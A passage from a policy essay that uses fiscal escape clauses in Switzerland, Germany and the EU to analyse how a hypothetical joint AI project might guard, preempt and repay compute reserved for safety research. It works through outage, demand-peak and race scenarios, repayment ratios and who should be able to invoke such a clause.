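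Trade law offers some evidence that the burden attached to an escape clause affects whether governments use it. A country that used the escape clause in the main postwar trade agreement, the GATT, had to compensate the exporting countries or accept retaliation. It could avoid compensating them by accusing foreign firms of "dumping", or selling below fair value, and imposing a duty on their goods. Rosendorff and Milner report 92 cases under the American escape-clause law between 1975 and 1990, of which 13 led to import relief for an industry. Countries had used the antidumping rules more than 2,000 times since 1970. The two counts cover different places and periods, so they don't isolate the effect of the burden, but they fit the prediction that governments will choose the easier way out of a commitment. OpenAI's quarterly budget was also an easier way out, because executives could use it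 to withhold compute without declaring anything.

The model assumes that whoever gains from the exception also bears the penalty. This is often false for national budgets, because one government borrows and a later one repays. The people deciding may then face a very low k, even if the written repayment terms are strict.

### Three clauses compared

Switzerland and Germany each have a "debt brake" in their constitution. The European Union has common limits for its member states, with one escape clause for a crisis affecting the whole Union or the euro area and another for individual states. The table shows how the EU has applied the clause for individual states to defence. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year.

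| Part of the clause | Switzerland | Germany | EU national clause for defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Exceptional developments beyond the federal government's control | A natural disaster or unusual emergency beyond the state's control that substantially harms its finances | Exceptional circumstances outside the state's control |
| Invoker | A majority of all members in each chamber of parliament | A majority of all members of the Bundestag, the lower house | The state applies, the Commission recommends, the Council decides |
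| Extent | No fixed cap | No fixed cap, but the borrowing must be connected to the emergency | 1.5% of GDP a year |
| Duration | One budget at a time | One budget year for each declaration | Four years, until the end of 2028 |
| Repayment | Within six years; by 2035 for pandemic debt | Under a plan adopted with the declaration, within an "appropriate" period | No separate repayment, but later budgets must be tighter |

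### Switzerland's account for extraordinary spending

The constitution of the Swiss Confederation (1999) requires the federal government to balance its income and spending over time. *The Swiss Debt Brake*, a scholarly account of the rule, gives the formula for the annual ceiling:

spending ceiling = expected revenue × (trend output ÷ actual output)

If output is 2% below trend and the government expects CHF 80 billion in revenue, it may spend CHF 81.6 billion. The government therefore doesn't need an emergency vote in an ordinary recession, which leaves the escape clause for rarer events.

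Parliament can raise the ceiling for "exceptional financial requirements". According to *Debt brake*, a Library of Congress report, this takes an absolute majority in both chambers. That means 101 of 200 members in one and 24 of 46 in the other, so an absence in effect counts as a no vote. A governing coalition can still reach that number fairly easily. The budget law excludes any need below 0.5% of the ceiling, which would be CHF 400 million on a ceiling of CHF 80 billion. The cause must also be exceptional and beyond the government's control, except in some technical accounting cases.

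The repayment rule is the most unusual part of the Swiss system. The government records extraordinary spending in a separate "amortisation account" and normally has six years to eliminate any shortfall through surpluses in its ordinary budget. The account shows how much the government still owes, so a minister cannot simply forget the exception after the crisis.

The Swiss Federal Finance Administration expected the pandemic to leave the account CHF 25–30 billion short at the end of 2022. Repaying that within the six-year deadline would have taken CHF 4–5 billion a year, so parliament extended the deadline to 2035 and chose to rely on future surpluses instead of ordering cuts. The extension was defensible, because abrupt cuts could have hurt an economy that was just recovering. But parliament had still relaxed the deadline the first time it would have been very painful to meet.

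Repayment has been slow. According to the Swiss Federal Finance Administration's *State Financial Statements 2024*, the government ran an overall deficit of CHF 80 million in 2024. Its extraordinary budget had a deficit of about CHF 900 million, which implies an ordinary surplus of roughly CHF 800 million. Spending under new exceptions therefore used up the whole surplus that could have gone towards repaying earlier exceptional spending.

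Those new exceptions recurred every year. In *Debt brake*, the Swiss Federal Finance Administration counted 2023 as the fourth year in a row with extraordinary payments. That year's payments were entirely for people who had fled Ukraine. The 2026 budget still classed CHF 470 million of such costs as extraordinary, four years after the invasion. Those costs move into the ordinary budget in 2027, which the Administration's *Compliance with the debt brake* describes as the first year in seven with no extraordinary needs planned.

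Frank Marty of economiesuisse, the Swiss business federation, told Swissinfo in *extraordinary Swiss spending meets the Debt Brake* that the idea of "cheating the debt brake" through extraordinary spending had taken hold. The government's 2024 budget seemed to support him. Le News' *Swiss government approves blow out budget for 2024* (2023) reported a planned deficit of CHF 6.7 billion and said only CHF 0.5 billion of it counted as ordinary. But the final accounts were far better than planned, and the planned return of refugee costs to the ordinary budget suggests that Swiss exceptions can end, though slowly. A joint project could copy the rule that a need stops being an emergency once managers can foresee it in next year's budget.

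### A German court examines an emergency

Germany's constitution limits the federal government's structural borrowing, which excludes the effects of the business cycle, to 0.35% of GDP a year. Article 115 lets the Bundestag exceed the limit in an emergency if it adopts a repayment plan at the same time. Germany suspended the limit for three years from 2020 because of the pandemic (OSW, *Germany*, 2023).

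In April 2021, the Bundestag declared an emergency and raised that year's authorised borrowing from about €180 billion to €240 billion. The government did not need the extra €60 billion. Parliament then moved the unused borrowing rights to the Energy and Climate Fund, later renamed the Climate and Transformation Fund, so that the government could borrow the money in later years without counting it against those years' limits. The law took effect in February 2022 but applied retroactively to 2021. The opposition's 197 Christian Democrat members challenged the law.

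On 15 November 2023, the court declared the law void. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 is void* (2023) gives three grounds, each of them sufficient alone:

- **Causation.** Parliament had not adequately shown how the borrowing was connected to the pandemic. The government argued that climate investment would help the economy recover, but the fund and its programmes predated the pandemic.
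- **Timing of use.** A declaration of emergency covers one budget year. Parliament could not store borrowing rights from 2021 and use them in normal years.
- **Timing of the decision.** Parliament had to adopt a supplementary budget before the end of the year it applied to.

The judges did not dispute that the pandemic was an emergency. They gave parliament wide discretion to decide whether a measure was connected to it, and did not ask whether the amount was proportionate. But they held that this discretion narrows the longer a crisis lasts and the more parliament has already borrowed. Parliament must then give more detailed reasons, showing whether earlier measures worked and what it has learned from them. In this case, it had not even explained why the original €60 billion went unspent.

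This standard would suit a joint project well. Suppose the project takes 1.68 million accelerator-hours from its safety teams during a genuine outage, needs only 1 million, and saves the other 680,000 for an unrelated training run next year. A charter could require management to return unused hours as soon as the outage ends, and to give fuller reasons for each extension than for the original seizure.

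The court case also shows that opponents of an emergency measure need the right to challenge it. A quarter of the Bundestag's members can ask the court to review a law, so the opposition could bring the case without the government's consent. But the judgment came almost 21 months after the law took effect, and the court had refused to restrict the use of the money in the meantime. Such a delay would matter more for computing time, which can't be recovered once used, than for public debt, where a court can still cancel borrowing rights that the government hasn't used.

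Even after the government lost the €60 billion, the Bundestag suspended the debt brake again in December 2023 by declaring an emergency for that year, the fourth in a row. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Exceptional emergency situation also in 2023* argued for returning to the debt brake, partly because moderate debt leaves room to borrow in the next crisis. The foundation is close to the party that brought the case, but the argument is sound for any reserve, because using it in a doubtful emergency leaves less for a clear one.

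Repayment is the weaker part of the German clause because "appropriate" has no fixed meaning. Parliament's first pandemic repayment plan would have started in 2023 and run for 20 years. In 2022, Parliament adopted a new schedule that runs from 2028 to 2058, so most of the politicians who voted for the borrowing will have left office long before the last payment.

### From an emergency to a permanent exemption

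In March 2025, Germany amended its debt limit to exempt spending above 1% of GDP on defence and some related purposes, such as civil protection, intelligence and aid to countries under attack. If Germany spent 3% of GDP on these purposes, it could borrow 2% of GDP outside the limit, almost six times the 0.35% that the limit allows. The exemption has no cap, end date or repayment plan.

The same amendment created a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate investment, with €100 billion for the Climate and Transformation Fund, more than the court had taken away in 2023. This time parliament approved the money openly, with two-thirds majorities in both chambers, instead of presenting climate investment as a response to the pandemic.

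Supporters had a good argument for changing the constitution. Germany expected to need a larger army for many years, and declaring an emergency every year to pay for it would have been dishonest. But the change also removed much of the pressure to choose between defence and other spending, and it gives ministers a reason to describe borderline projects as defence. The timing makes even the two-thirds requirement look weaker. The outgoing Bundestag passed the amendment after an election because parties that might have blocked it were about to hold more than a third of the seats in the new one.

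Rosendorff and Milner's model helps explain the choice, although Germany did not break its rule. The court had made the emergency clause harder to use, and the large parties could agree on an amendment, so they changed the rule. A strict preemption clause could likewise lead the members of a joint project to change the charter if they could easily amend it. The amendment procedure should therefore be at least as demanding as the clause, and perhaps include a waiting period, so that members about to lose their majority can't rush a change through.

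### The European Union's widening exception

EU countries are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP and, under rules in force since 2024, to follow an agreed path for spending. In March 2020, the EU activated its general escape clause for all members because of the pandemic. The clause remained active until the end of 2023, and by its last year the EU was justifying it by the war in Ukraine and high energy prices instead of the pandemic. The 2024 rules limit the general clause to a year at a time, but the EU can renew it.

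The national clause is for circumstances that hit a particular country. According to the Council of the European Union, a deviation must not endanger the country's finances over the medium term, and the Council must set a time limit. But in March 2025 the Commission invited every member state to make coordinated use of the clause for defence. Euronews (2025) reported that finance ministers approved the first 15 applications on 8 July. Germany followed, according to StratPost's *EU Council clears Germany's defence spending plans*, and Austria became the 17th user in February 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026). Yeni Şafak's *EU warns 11 states on spending rules, seeks escalation for Bulgaria, Hungary* reported 19 users by 24 November 2026.

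Of the EU's 27 members, 19 now have an exception designed for unusual national circumstances. The war is plainly outside their control, and a threat to the whole continent can justify a common response. But the approval procedure is a weak check when so many states want the same thing, because the ministers who vote on an application mostly represent countries that already have the exception or may soon ask for it. Rosendorff and Milner make the same point about trade, where governments tolerate each other's exceptions because they may want one themselves. The members of a joint project might likewise tolerate each other's seizures of safety compute if each expected to benefit from one at some point.

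The clause's purpose has also widened. In June 2025, Pieter Hasekamp, chair of the advisory European Fiscal Board, warned in Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board recommends fiscal restraint for euro area* that defence flexibility must not become a "back door" for looser budgets. A year later, after war in the Middle East caused an energy shock, the Commission proposed to cover energy as well. The new allowance is fairly narrow. WAM's *European Commission extends flexibility for spending on energy security* (2026) gives limits of 0.3% of GDP a year and 0.6% in total from 2026 to 2028, and the measures must help countries stop using fossil fuels.

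The overall limit of 1.5% of GDP has mostly held. *EU extends defense fiscal flexibility to energy investments* (Çakırtekin, 2026) reports that when the economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, announced the change, he said the few states already using the full 1.5% for defence could exceed it, subject to another check on their finances. According to WAM, the notice the Commission adopted in August kept the total at 1.5%.

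### Italy's exception and the bill after 2028

Italy applied to use the clause, but its 2025 deficit was 3.1% of GDP. According to Il Foglio's *Deviation without breach* (2026), the economy minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, said in September 2026 that activating the clause would have been "a foregone conclusion and automatic" with a deficit below 3%. If Giorgetti was right, a tenth of a percentage point affected the ease of approval more than anything about the threat did. The test has some justification because a country with weak finances is more likely to have trouble repaying. But it also made approval close to routine for any country that met it.

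Ministers approved Italy's request in November. Adnkronos' *Ue, ok Ecofin a flessibilità Italia per la difesa e l'energia* sets out the terms. Italy must report twice a year to the Commission, which will check whether each energy measure qualifies. Italy's defence spending stayed at 1.3% of GDP from 2024 to 2026, and the government plans to raise it by up to 0.9 percentage points by the end of 2028. Much of the emergency spending will therefore begin more than four years after Russia's full-scale invasion. The German court's reasoning would require a particularly detailed explanation for that delay.

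The EU will not record Italy's permitted deviations as debits in the account that normally tracks departures from the spending path. Switzerland, by contrast, records all extraordinary spending in an account and must offset it. If Italy uses its full allowance, the Commission expects its 2028 deficit to be 1.1 percentage points of GDP higher than on the original path, and its debt 1.3 points higher. Italy has promised to make the necessary correction in its next budget plan, but it has an election before then.

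Heimberger (2026), in *Europe's Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires*, expects the pressure to cut budgets to return in 2029. Heimberger considers social protection, which makes up around 40% of government spending in the EU, the most exposed item. Repayment could therefore fall largely on people who had no say in the exception and gained little from it. The same would happen in a joint project if it returned compute to its safety teams by cutting another research group's share, while the managers who had used the accelerators kept theirs.

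The need for higher defence spending is unlikely to end when the clause expires in 2028. Yeni Şafak reports that the Commission expects EU defence spending to rise from 1.9% of GDP in 2026 to 2.2% in 2028. Countries can keep using the exception after 2028 for military equipment ordered before the deadline, within the same cap. If defence spending stays high, governments will have to raise taxes, cut other spending or ask for another exception. Germany has already taken a fourth option at the national level by exempting defence permanently.

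In November 2026, the Commission warned 11 states that their 2027 spending might exceed the agreed limits, even though at least six of them already had the defence exception, which gives them more room to borrow. The outlook was better for Italy, whose deficit the Commission expected to stay below 3% in 2027 and 2028 after taking the clause into account, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages*.

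### Do escape clauses weaken compliance?

Governments often break numerical fiscal limits set in law, with or without an emergency. *When and why do countries break their national fiscal rules?* (Reuter, 2019) examined 51 national rules in EU countries between 1995 and 2015 and found average compliance of about 50%. *Fiscal Guardrails against High Debt and Looming Spending Pressures* (Acalin, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) put the worldwide average at about 60%. The samples differ, so the ten-point gap is not evidence of improvement.

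It is harder to say how much of this is due to escape clauses. In comments on an early version of Reuter's study, Perez (2016) noted that about 30% of the rules had escape clauses, but the analysis did not directly account for their use. A government that lawfully exceeded its limit could therefore look much like one that ignored it.

The pandemic provides better evidence on what happens after countries use these exceptions. Acalin and colleagues found that flexible rules let governments act quickly when it began. More than two-thirds of countries with fiscal rules have revised them since, but compliance has often failed to improve after the escape clauses expired, and many countries had no credible plan for returning to their limits. This suggests that an end date achieves little unless the rule also specifies how to return to the limits. It does not prove that the clauses caused the later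 breaches, because the pandemic would have left large debts anyway and many countries were breaking their rules before it.

Some countries have a procedure for returning to their debt limits, known as a correction mechanism, which fixes in advance what triggers a correction, how long it may take and what the government must do. Acalin and colleagues estimate that strong mechanisms lower the extra interest that lenders demand from a government by 0.3 to 0.75 percentage points, which would save €300–750 million a year on €100 billion of borrowing. Some of the difference may exist because careful governments are more likely to adopt these mechanisms, but lenders evidently value a credible plan for returning to the limit. The prospect of higher interest also gives governments a reason to keep their promises. A joint AI project would lack a similar incentive, since nobody would charge it more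 for chips for breaking a promise to its safety teams.

Revising a rule repeatedly can make it meaningless even without an emergency. Alonso and colleagues removed Nigeria from the IMF's database because the country changed its deficit or spending targets so often from year to year that they no longer counted as a fiscal rule. A safety share that the members renegotiated in every budget would have the same problem, even if the project met each year's figure.

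Independent monitoring seems to help. In a working-paper version of the study, Reuter (2017) found that compliance was more likely where an independent body monitored and enforced the rule and issued alerts in real time. But Alonso and colleagues count only 54 independent fiscal watchdogs, so fewer than half of the countries with fiscal rules have one. Real-time alerts should be easier to arrange for computing power than for public spending. A government may not know its deficit until months after the year ends, but an outside monitor with access to a joint project's scheduler could see within minutes that the safety teams had lost accelerators.

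## One clause tested on an outage, a demand peak and a rival's advance

An outside monitor who saw the safety teams lose accelerators would need a written rule to judge whether the project was entitled to take them. The clause below illustrates such a rule for the hypothetical joint project, but no treaty or published proposal contains it.

*Illustrative preemption clause*

1. The project reserves 20,000 of its 100,000 accelerators for alignment and safety research.
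2. The project may take reserved accelerators for other work during an outage that disables at least 20,000 accelerators for more than 24 hours, during a demand peak that it cannot meet even after limiting use, or when a rival's advance threatens its lead.
3. In an outage, it may take all the reserved accelerators until it completes repairs. In a demand peak, it may take 10,000 for 14 days. Against a rival, it may take all of them for six months.
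4. The director invokes the clause in an outage or a demand peak. Two-thirds of the founding members must approve its use against a rival.
5. The project returns 1.25 accelerator-hours for each one it takes, starting when the emergency ends.

A negotiation could easily produce terms like these, which give managers broad triggers and give the safety teams time limits and a repayment ratio above 1. Normally, the project uses 50,000 accelerators to develop models and 30,000 to serve users and monitor its deployed models.

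### An outage of 40,000 accelerators

Suppose a fire at an electrical substation cuts off 40,000 accelerators for ten days. The project could divide the remaining 60,000 in three ways, shown here on the assumption that model development and user services share their part of the loss in proportion:

| Rule | Safety research | Model development | Users and monitoring | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
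| Pro rata cut | 12,000 | 30,000 | 18,000 | Everyone loses 40% |
| Fixed floor | 20,000 | 25,000 | 15,000 | Safety loses nothing; the others lose half |
| Full preemption | 0 | 37,500 | 22,500 | Safety loses everything; the others lose a quarter |

Over the ten days, the safety teams lose 1.92 million accelerator-hours under the pro rata cut and 4.8 million under full preemption, which the illustrative clause allows. Full preemption also gives managers less reason to prevent outages, because the safety teams absorb half of the loss of 40,000 accelerators. Better backup power might have avoided that loss, and under a fixed floor the managers who decide how much to spend on reliability would bear all of it.

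The pro rata cut has the advantage that nobody has to declare an emergency, and it may even happen by itself. If the project put half of its accelerators in the United States, as Forethought proposes, and spread the reserved ones evenly, 10,000 of the reserved ones would be there. A fire that disabled 40,000 of the 50,000 American machines would disable about 8,000 of those 10,000, leaving the safety teams with 12,000 before anyone had made a decision. To honour a fixed floor, the project would have to stop other jobs and give 8,000 of their machines to the safety teams, so the floor has to guarantee a number of accelerators, not particular ones.

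Management can divide the 40,000 unreserved accelerators as it likes, so a floor doesn't have to halve users' service. That loss, shown in the table, seems to be the best argument against a floor. Management could keep 30,000 accelerators for users and monitoring and leave 10,000 for model development. Under Gan's square-root rule, development would then run at 45% of its normal pace, and the next model would slip by about five and a half days.

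This outage therefore doesn't justify taking any reserved accelerators, although it is twice as large as the clause requires. The project could run its essential services without them until more than 50,000 accelerators had failed. A better clause would apply only when the unreserved accelerators cannot run those services, and would let the project take only enough to cover the shortfall. If 65,000 accelerators failed, the project would stop model development, take 15,000 from the safety teams and leave them 5,000.

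### A demand peak of 14 days

Now suppose that a new feature becomes as popular as OpenAI's image generator did in 2025, and the director takes 10,000 reserved accelerators for the full 14 days:

10,000 × 24 × 14 = 3.36 million accelerator-hours taken

3.36 million × 1.25 = 4.2 million accelerator-hours owed

If the safety teams then receive 5,000 accelerators on top of their usual 20,000, the project repays the debt in 35 days. By then, seven weeks after the peak began, the teams have had 840,000 more accelerator-hours than they would have had without the peak.

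Part of that surplus offsets the fleet's growth. On average, the project returns each hour about 25 days after taking it. If the fleet doubles every six months, it grows by about 10% in that time, so a ratio of 1.10 would restore the safety teams' share of the total. The rest of the 1.25 compensates them for the delay. However, the clause sets when the project must start returning hours but not how fast. With only 1,000 extra accelerators, returning them all would take 175 days, and offsetting growth alone would require a ratio of 1.43. The clause therefore needs a deadline or a minimum rate for returning the hours.

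It also lets management choose the safety teams over model development as the source of the accelerators. Gan's model allows a rough comparison of the two. It assumes that half of the safety learning at a 5% share of compute would continue without any dedicated compute, for instance from studying deployed models, and that the rest rises with the square root of the share:

rate of safety learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

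The rate is 1.5 at a 20% share and 1.21 at 10%. Taking 10,000 accelerators from the safety teams for 14 days therefore loses about 2.7 days of safety learning, while taking them from model development would lose 1.5 days of capability progress. Nobody has measured either curve, but delaying the next model by a day and a half is a small sacrifice to avoid seizing safety compute.

Users could also bear more of the shortage themselves. Gan examines a closely related choice, whether to take extra safety compute from customers or from capability research, both of which leave the safety teams' accelerators alone. The answer depends mainly on what happens when the most intense period of AI development ends. If most of the research chips could then serve customers, slowing research would postpone a large benefit to them, so customers lose less by giving up some service now. If the chips could not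 be reused, research should contribute too. In Gan's main scenario, the answer changes at a customer share of 63.5% after that period.

A project short of 10,000 accelerators could also ask to rent them from other owners. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. However, Epoch AI expects that the leading developers may control much more of the supply within a few years.

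However, the project should not be able to repay the safety teams in cash. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy in 2024, told 80,000 Hours that computing power could become extremely expensive when AI starts to automate AI research, because developers will want it to train more powerful models. The best models might not be for sale. A payment that would buy 4.2 million accelerator-hours today might buy far fewer by then. Cotra suggested that a funder could own chips, rent them out in ordinary times and use them for safety work when prices soared. The safety teams' reserved compute would already serve that purpose if the project could not take it.

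### What a six-month seizure would gain

If two-thirds of the founding members agree that a rival threatens the project's lead, the clause lets the project take all 20,000 accelerators for six months. That is 87.6 million accelerator-hours, half of what the safety teams should receive in a year.

Model development would grow from 50,000 accelerators to 70,000. If its pace scales with the square root of compute, as in Gan, it would rise by 18%, adding about 33 days of progress over six months. The rate of safety learning would fall from 1.5 to 0.5, because only the part that needs no dedicated compute would continue. Over the same six months, the project would lose as much safety learning as it normally gains in four.

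Whether 33 days would decide the race depends on how close it is. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at roughly four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US developers stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American work. With a lead that large, 33 days would rarely matter. But Cotra expects the leading companies to be within about a month of each other when AI begins to automate much of AI research, and the seizure could cause a rival that close to lose.

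If the final gap is equally likely to fall anywhere from an eight-month lead for the rival to an eight-month lead for the project, the seizure changes the winner in about 7% of cases. Suppose things go well 80% of the time when the project wins and 60% when the rival does, as in the guesses used earlier for a single company's restraint. The faster pace then adds about 1.4 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome. The seizure is worthwhile only if losing four months of safety learning reduces that chance by less than 1.4 points.

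Six months without any dedicated compute would probably raise the chance of catastrophe by more than 1.4 points. In Gan's main scenario, keeping safety's share at about 15% for 18 months, instead of 5%, lowers that chance by 17 points, from 75% to 58%. These figures are conditional and built on other people's risk judgments, but the difference is large enough to make an increase of less than 1.4 points hard to believe.

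Supporters of a seizure could reply that the project would later use its larger lead for safety. Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. Suppose the project uses its extra 33 days to stop all other work and put all 100,000 accelerators on safety research. By Gan's formula, it would gain two months' worth of learning at its normal rate, half of what it had given up. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the pace of capability research rises with the square root of compute. If the pace rose in proportion to compute, the project would gain 2.4 months from the seizure instead of 33 days, and using all of that time for safety would recover slightly more than the loss. The project would also have to keep its promise to stop once it was ahead.

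### The fair repayment ratio

The illustrative clause promises 1.25 hours for each hour taken, whatever the emergency. In a race, the project might not repay in time. Call the decisive period the time during which safety work can still affect how the most dangerous systems turn out. Let p be the chance that this period ends before repayment, and let d be the usefulness of a later hour compared with an hour now, if the period has not ended. When the project returns r hours for each hour it took, their expected value is

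r × (1 − p) × d

For the safety teams to lose nothing on average, this must equal 1, so

fair ratio = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) × d)

| Chance that the decisive period ends first | Fair ratio if d = 0.9 | Fair ratio if d = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 1.23 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 2.22 | 1.33 |
| 90% | 11.1 | 6.67 |

A ratio of 1.25 is about right for a 14-day demand peak if p is 10% and d is 0.9. If p is 50%, the same ratio gives back only 56% of the value the project took. As p approaches 1, the fair ratio grows without limit.

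Returning the hours also takes longer at a higher ratio, which raises p. At 2.22, the project would owe nearly 195 million accelerator-hours for its six-month seizure. Even if it doubled the safety teams' usual supply, it would need more than 13 months to return them, and would finish over 19 months after the seizure began. The AI Futures Project's worked example allows only 18 months for full-speed progress from AI that can do all of a company's coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. If the seizure began at the start of that period, the project could return all the hours by its end only if the ratio was below about 2, even with the doubled supply.

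Cotra's hopes for safety depend on the period after AI becomes very capable but before it becomes uncontrollable. She thinks AI could do a great deal of safety research in that time if it lasts at least six months or a year. A six-month seizure of the reserved compute could cover the whole period. The charter should forbid such a seizure outright, because replacement compute would probably come too late to be useful.

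### Whether later hours will be worth more

A value of d above 1 is quite possible. In April 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which nine of its AI agents worked on an open-ended safety research problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents closed 97% of the performance gap, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. If AI researchers continue to improve, the same accelerators could produce much more safety research next year. The AI Futures Project likewise considers time more valuable late in a rapid takeoff, because smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance.

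Better AI researchers are only one of the influences on d. In Gan's model, the value of safety work at any moment depends on how productive it is and how much of the danger is still ahead. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger falls in the second half of capability development. If safety research became twice as productive by the halfway point, equal shares of compute would be worth

2 × 0.75 = 1.5

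times as much then as at the start. But the halfway point comes about 15 months into Gan's 18-month scenario, when the fleet is nearly six times its original size. If learning depends on safety's share of compute, as Gan assumes, each accelerator-hour counts for much less by then, and d falls to about 0.26. If learning depends on the absolute amount of compute, d stays closer to 1.5. Researchers would have to settle this question before anyone could put a reliable number on d.

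Gan finds that safety research should generally get its largest share of compute, relative to customers, at the beginning. This could reverse only if the productivity of safety research grew by more than 5.5% a month. If productivity rose steadily with capability, it would have to more than triple over the period. The experiment with nine agents suggests such growth is possible, but it covered only one problem, which had a measurable score. Cotra expects AI to improve fastest at tasks where success can be recognised quickly, and much of alignment research fits that description better than policy or philosophy does.

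*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* disputes the common claim that most of the useful safety work will happen just before the most dangerous systems arrive. It suggests that people who believe this may lack ideas for earlier work, though it grants some logic in their reasoning. Early work would keep much of its value if AI researchers later built on it. For example, a team that had already learned which methods fail could direct thousands of AI agents better than a team starting from nothing.

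Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled when funders should spend their money. They tentatively recommended spending at least 5% of capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%, and estimated that funders were spending at most 3%. Unlike money, which can earn interest until it is needed, accelerator-hours are lost if they aren't used.

Management should not be allowed to use a high d to return fewer hours than it took. A minimum ratio of 1, which the formula could only raise, would prevent this. If later hours are worth more, the safety teams can choose to lend their accelerators now in exchange for hours later. They know their experiments best, and a manager who wants the accelerators has an incentive to overestimate d.

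### Should the guarantee survive a race?

Cotra gives a strong reason to protect the share when competition is fiercest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI to make later AI safe, but she notes that they don't say how much of their AI labour they will devote to this. She thinks the most likely way for the plan to fail is that the companies, under tremendous pressure from competitors, never move enough of that labour to safety. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 brilliant workers might assign only 100 to safety. A guarantee that lapsed whenever a rival drew close would have the same weakness.

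Rendall and colleagues add that a race has at most one winner and can increase the risk of war and of losing control over AI. An announced seizure could worsen these risks by revealing to the rival that the project believed it was racing. Keeping the seizure secret would avoid this, but would prevent outsiders from checking whether the project had followed its charter.

The case for yielding is that a project that loses the race may also lose its influence over safety. Cotra describes how a small lead could become decisive if AI speeds up its own development, because growth accelerates and whoever reaches a milestone first pulls further ahead. In that case, 33 days could be worth far more than the calculation above suggests. The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude* similarly warns that without reliable verification, other countries could ignore a pause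 and take the lead.

Keeping a 20% safety share sets the project back much less than pausing would, though, because the other 80,000 accelerators keep working. The project could also gain the same 33 days by taking the 20,000 accelerators from users. It would lose revenue, but a project that considered the race decisive should be willing to accept that. If the members refused to inconvenience users, they would have a hard time arguing that the threat was serious enough to stop safety research.

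The safety teams may also be unable to use all their compute. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that if powerful AI arrives very soon, the safety community probably won't spend most of its resources effectively before AI research is automated. At an assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour, the reserved share is worth $960,000 a day, enough for more than 50 experiments like the one with nine agents. To use all of it, the safety teams would need a steady supply of well-defined problems and enough people to check the answers.

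That is a reason to lend idle accelerators, with a right to recall them, rather than interrupt running experiments. It is also a reason to build up safety work gradually. Cotra doubts that a large company could suddenly redirect most of its AI labour to safety and would prefer a steady increase as AI improves. A six-month seizure would disrupt that increase, because the teams would lose momentum shortly before they might have to expand.

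A rival's advance could even be a reason to give safety more compute. The Institute for Progress proposes setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. Once developers crossed one, policy would encourage them to move resources to safety research or to practical uses of AI. If a rival was about to automate AI research, the joint project would probably be close to doing so too. A charter with both this rule and a preemption clause would then require the project to take accelerators from the safety teams and also to give them more. Its drafters would have to decide in advance which rule took priority.

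### How repeated seizures erode the share

Each emergency may look exceptional by itself. Suppose the members relax the clause so that the project may take all 20,000 accelerators for 30 days at a time without repaying them, and management does this four times a year. The safety teams then have no accelerators for 120 days:

20% × (1 − 120 ÷ 365) ≈ 13.4%

They have lost a third of their guarantee, although no seizure lasted longer than a month.

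A generous repayment ratio would not solve the problem if repayment was slow. At 1.25, the project would owe 18 million accelerator-hours after each 30-day seizure. With 5,000 extra accelerators, repayment would take 150 days, but the next seizure would start after about 61, when the project had repaid only about 7.3 million hours. By the end of the year, the project would still owe more than 42 million hours, and the safety teams would have received 16.8% of the project's compute.

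The clause should therefore bar a new seizure until the project has returned all the hours it took in earlier ones. The project could then make at most two or three such seizures in its first year, or more if it returned the hours faster, which would give managers a reason to return them quickly. An annual cap, like the limited stock of tokens in SPRUCE, would still be useful, because interruptions disrupt long experiments even when all the hours are returned. The clause would also need an exception for an outage that left essential services short of accelerators.

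### Who should invoke the clause

Each of the four obvious candidates suits some emergencies better than others:

| Invoker | Outage | Demand peak | Rival's advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Fast, and anyone can count the failed accelerators | Gains from the seizure | Gains from the seizure |
| Vote of member states | Too slow for the first hours | Members share the profits | Has the authority to decide, but members see different intelligence |
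| Head of safety | Might resist even a necessary seizure | Knows which experiments can wait | Can judge the harm to safety but not the rival's progress |
| Outside panel | Can check the facts afterwards | Can check whether management tried other sources first | Can weigh the gain against the harm if it sees the intelligence |

The director is a reasonable choice to reclaim reserved safety compute in an outage, provided the power lasts only a few days and covers only the shortfall. In a demand peak, both the director and the members have a conflict of interest. Under Forethought's draft treaty, members would receive profits in proportion to their investment, so the United States, as the largest investor, would gain most from putting paying users first.

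The head of safety is better placed to decide on a demand peak. If management needs the head of safety's consent, it has to offer terms that the safety teams prefer to keeping their accelerators, such as a higher repayment ratio or a later start date. But requiring consent gives little protection if the director can dismiss the head of safety for refusing. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a co-founder as one of its leaders and still couldn't get the compute it had been promised. The members would need to appoint the head of safety for a fixed term and make dismissal as difficult as amending the charter.

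Even a well-protected head of safety should not decide alone whether a rival's advance justifies seizing the reserved compute, because the job would make its holder cautious about any seizure, just as the director's job encourages seizures. An independent panel could hear both the director and the head of safety. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a possible model at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where three people review an employee's technical objection. Ideally, they have relevant expertise and come from outside the employee's chain of command. In an AI project, a representative could present the case to keep the employee anonymous, which would help junior safety researchers challenge a seizure.

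Finding qualified members for the panel would be hard. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had never heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, so a strong record in AI research would not be enough. Candidates could come from independent safety organisations such as METR and Redwood Research. Cotra similarly thinks legal minimums for safety research would require regulators with much deeper technical knowledge than governments have now.

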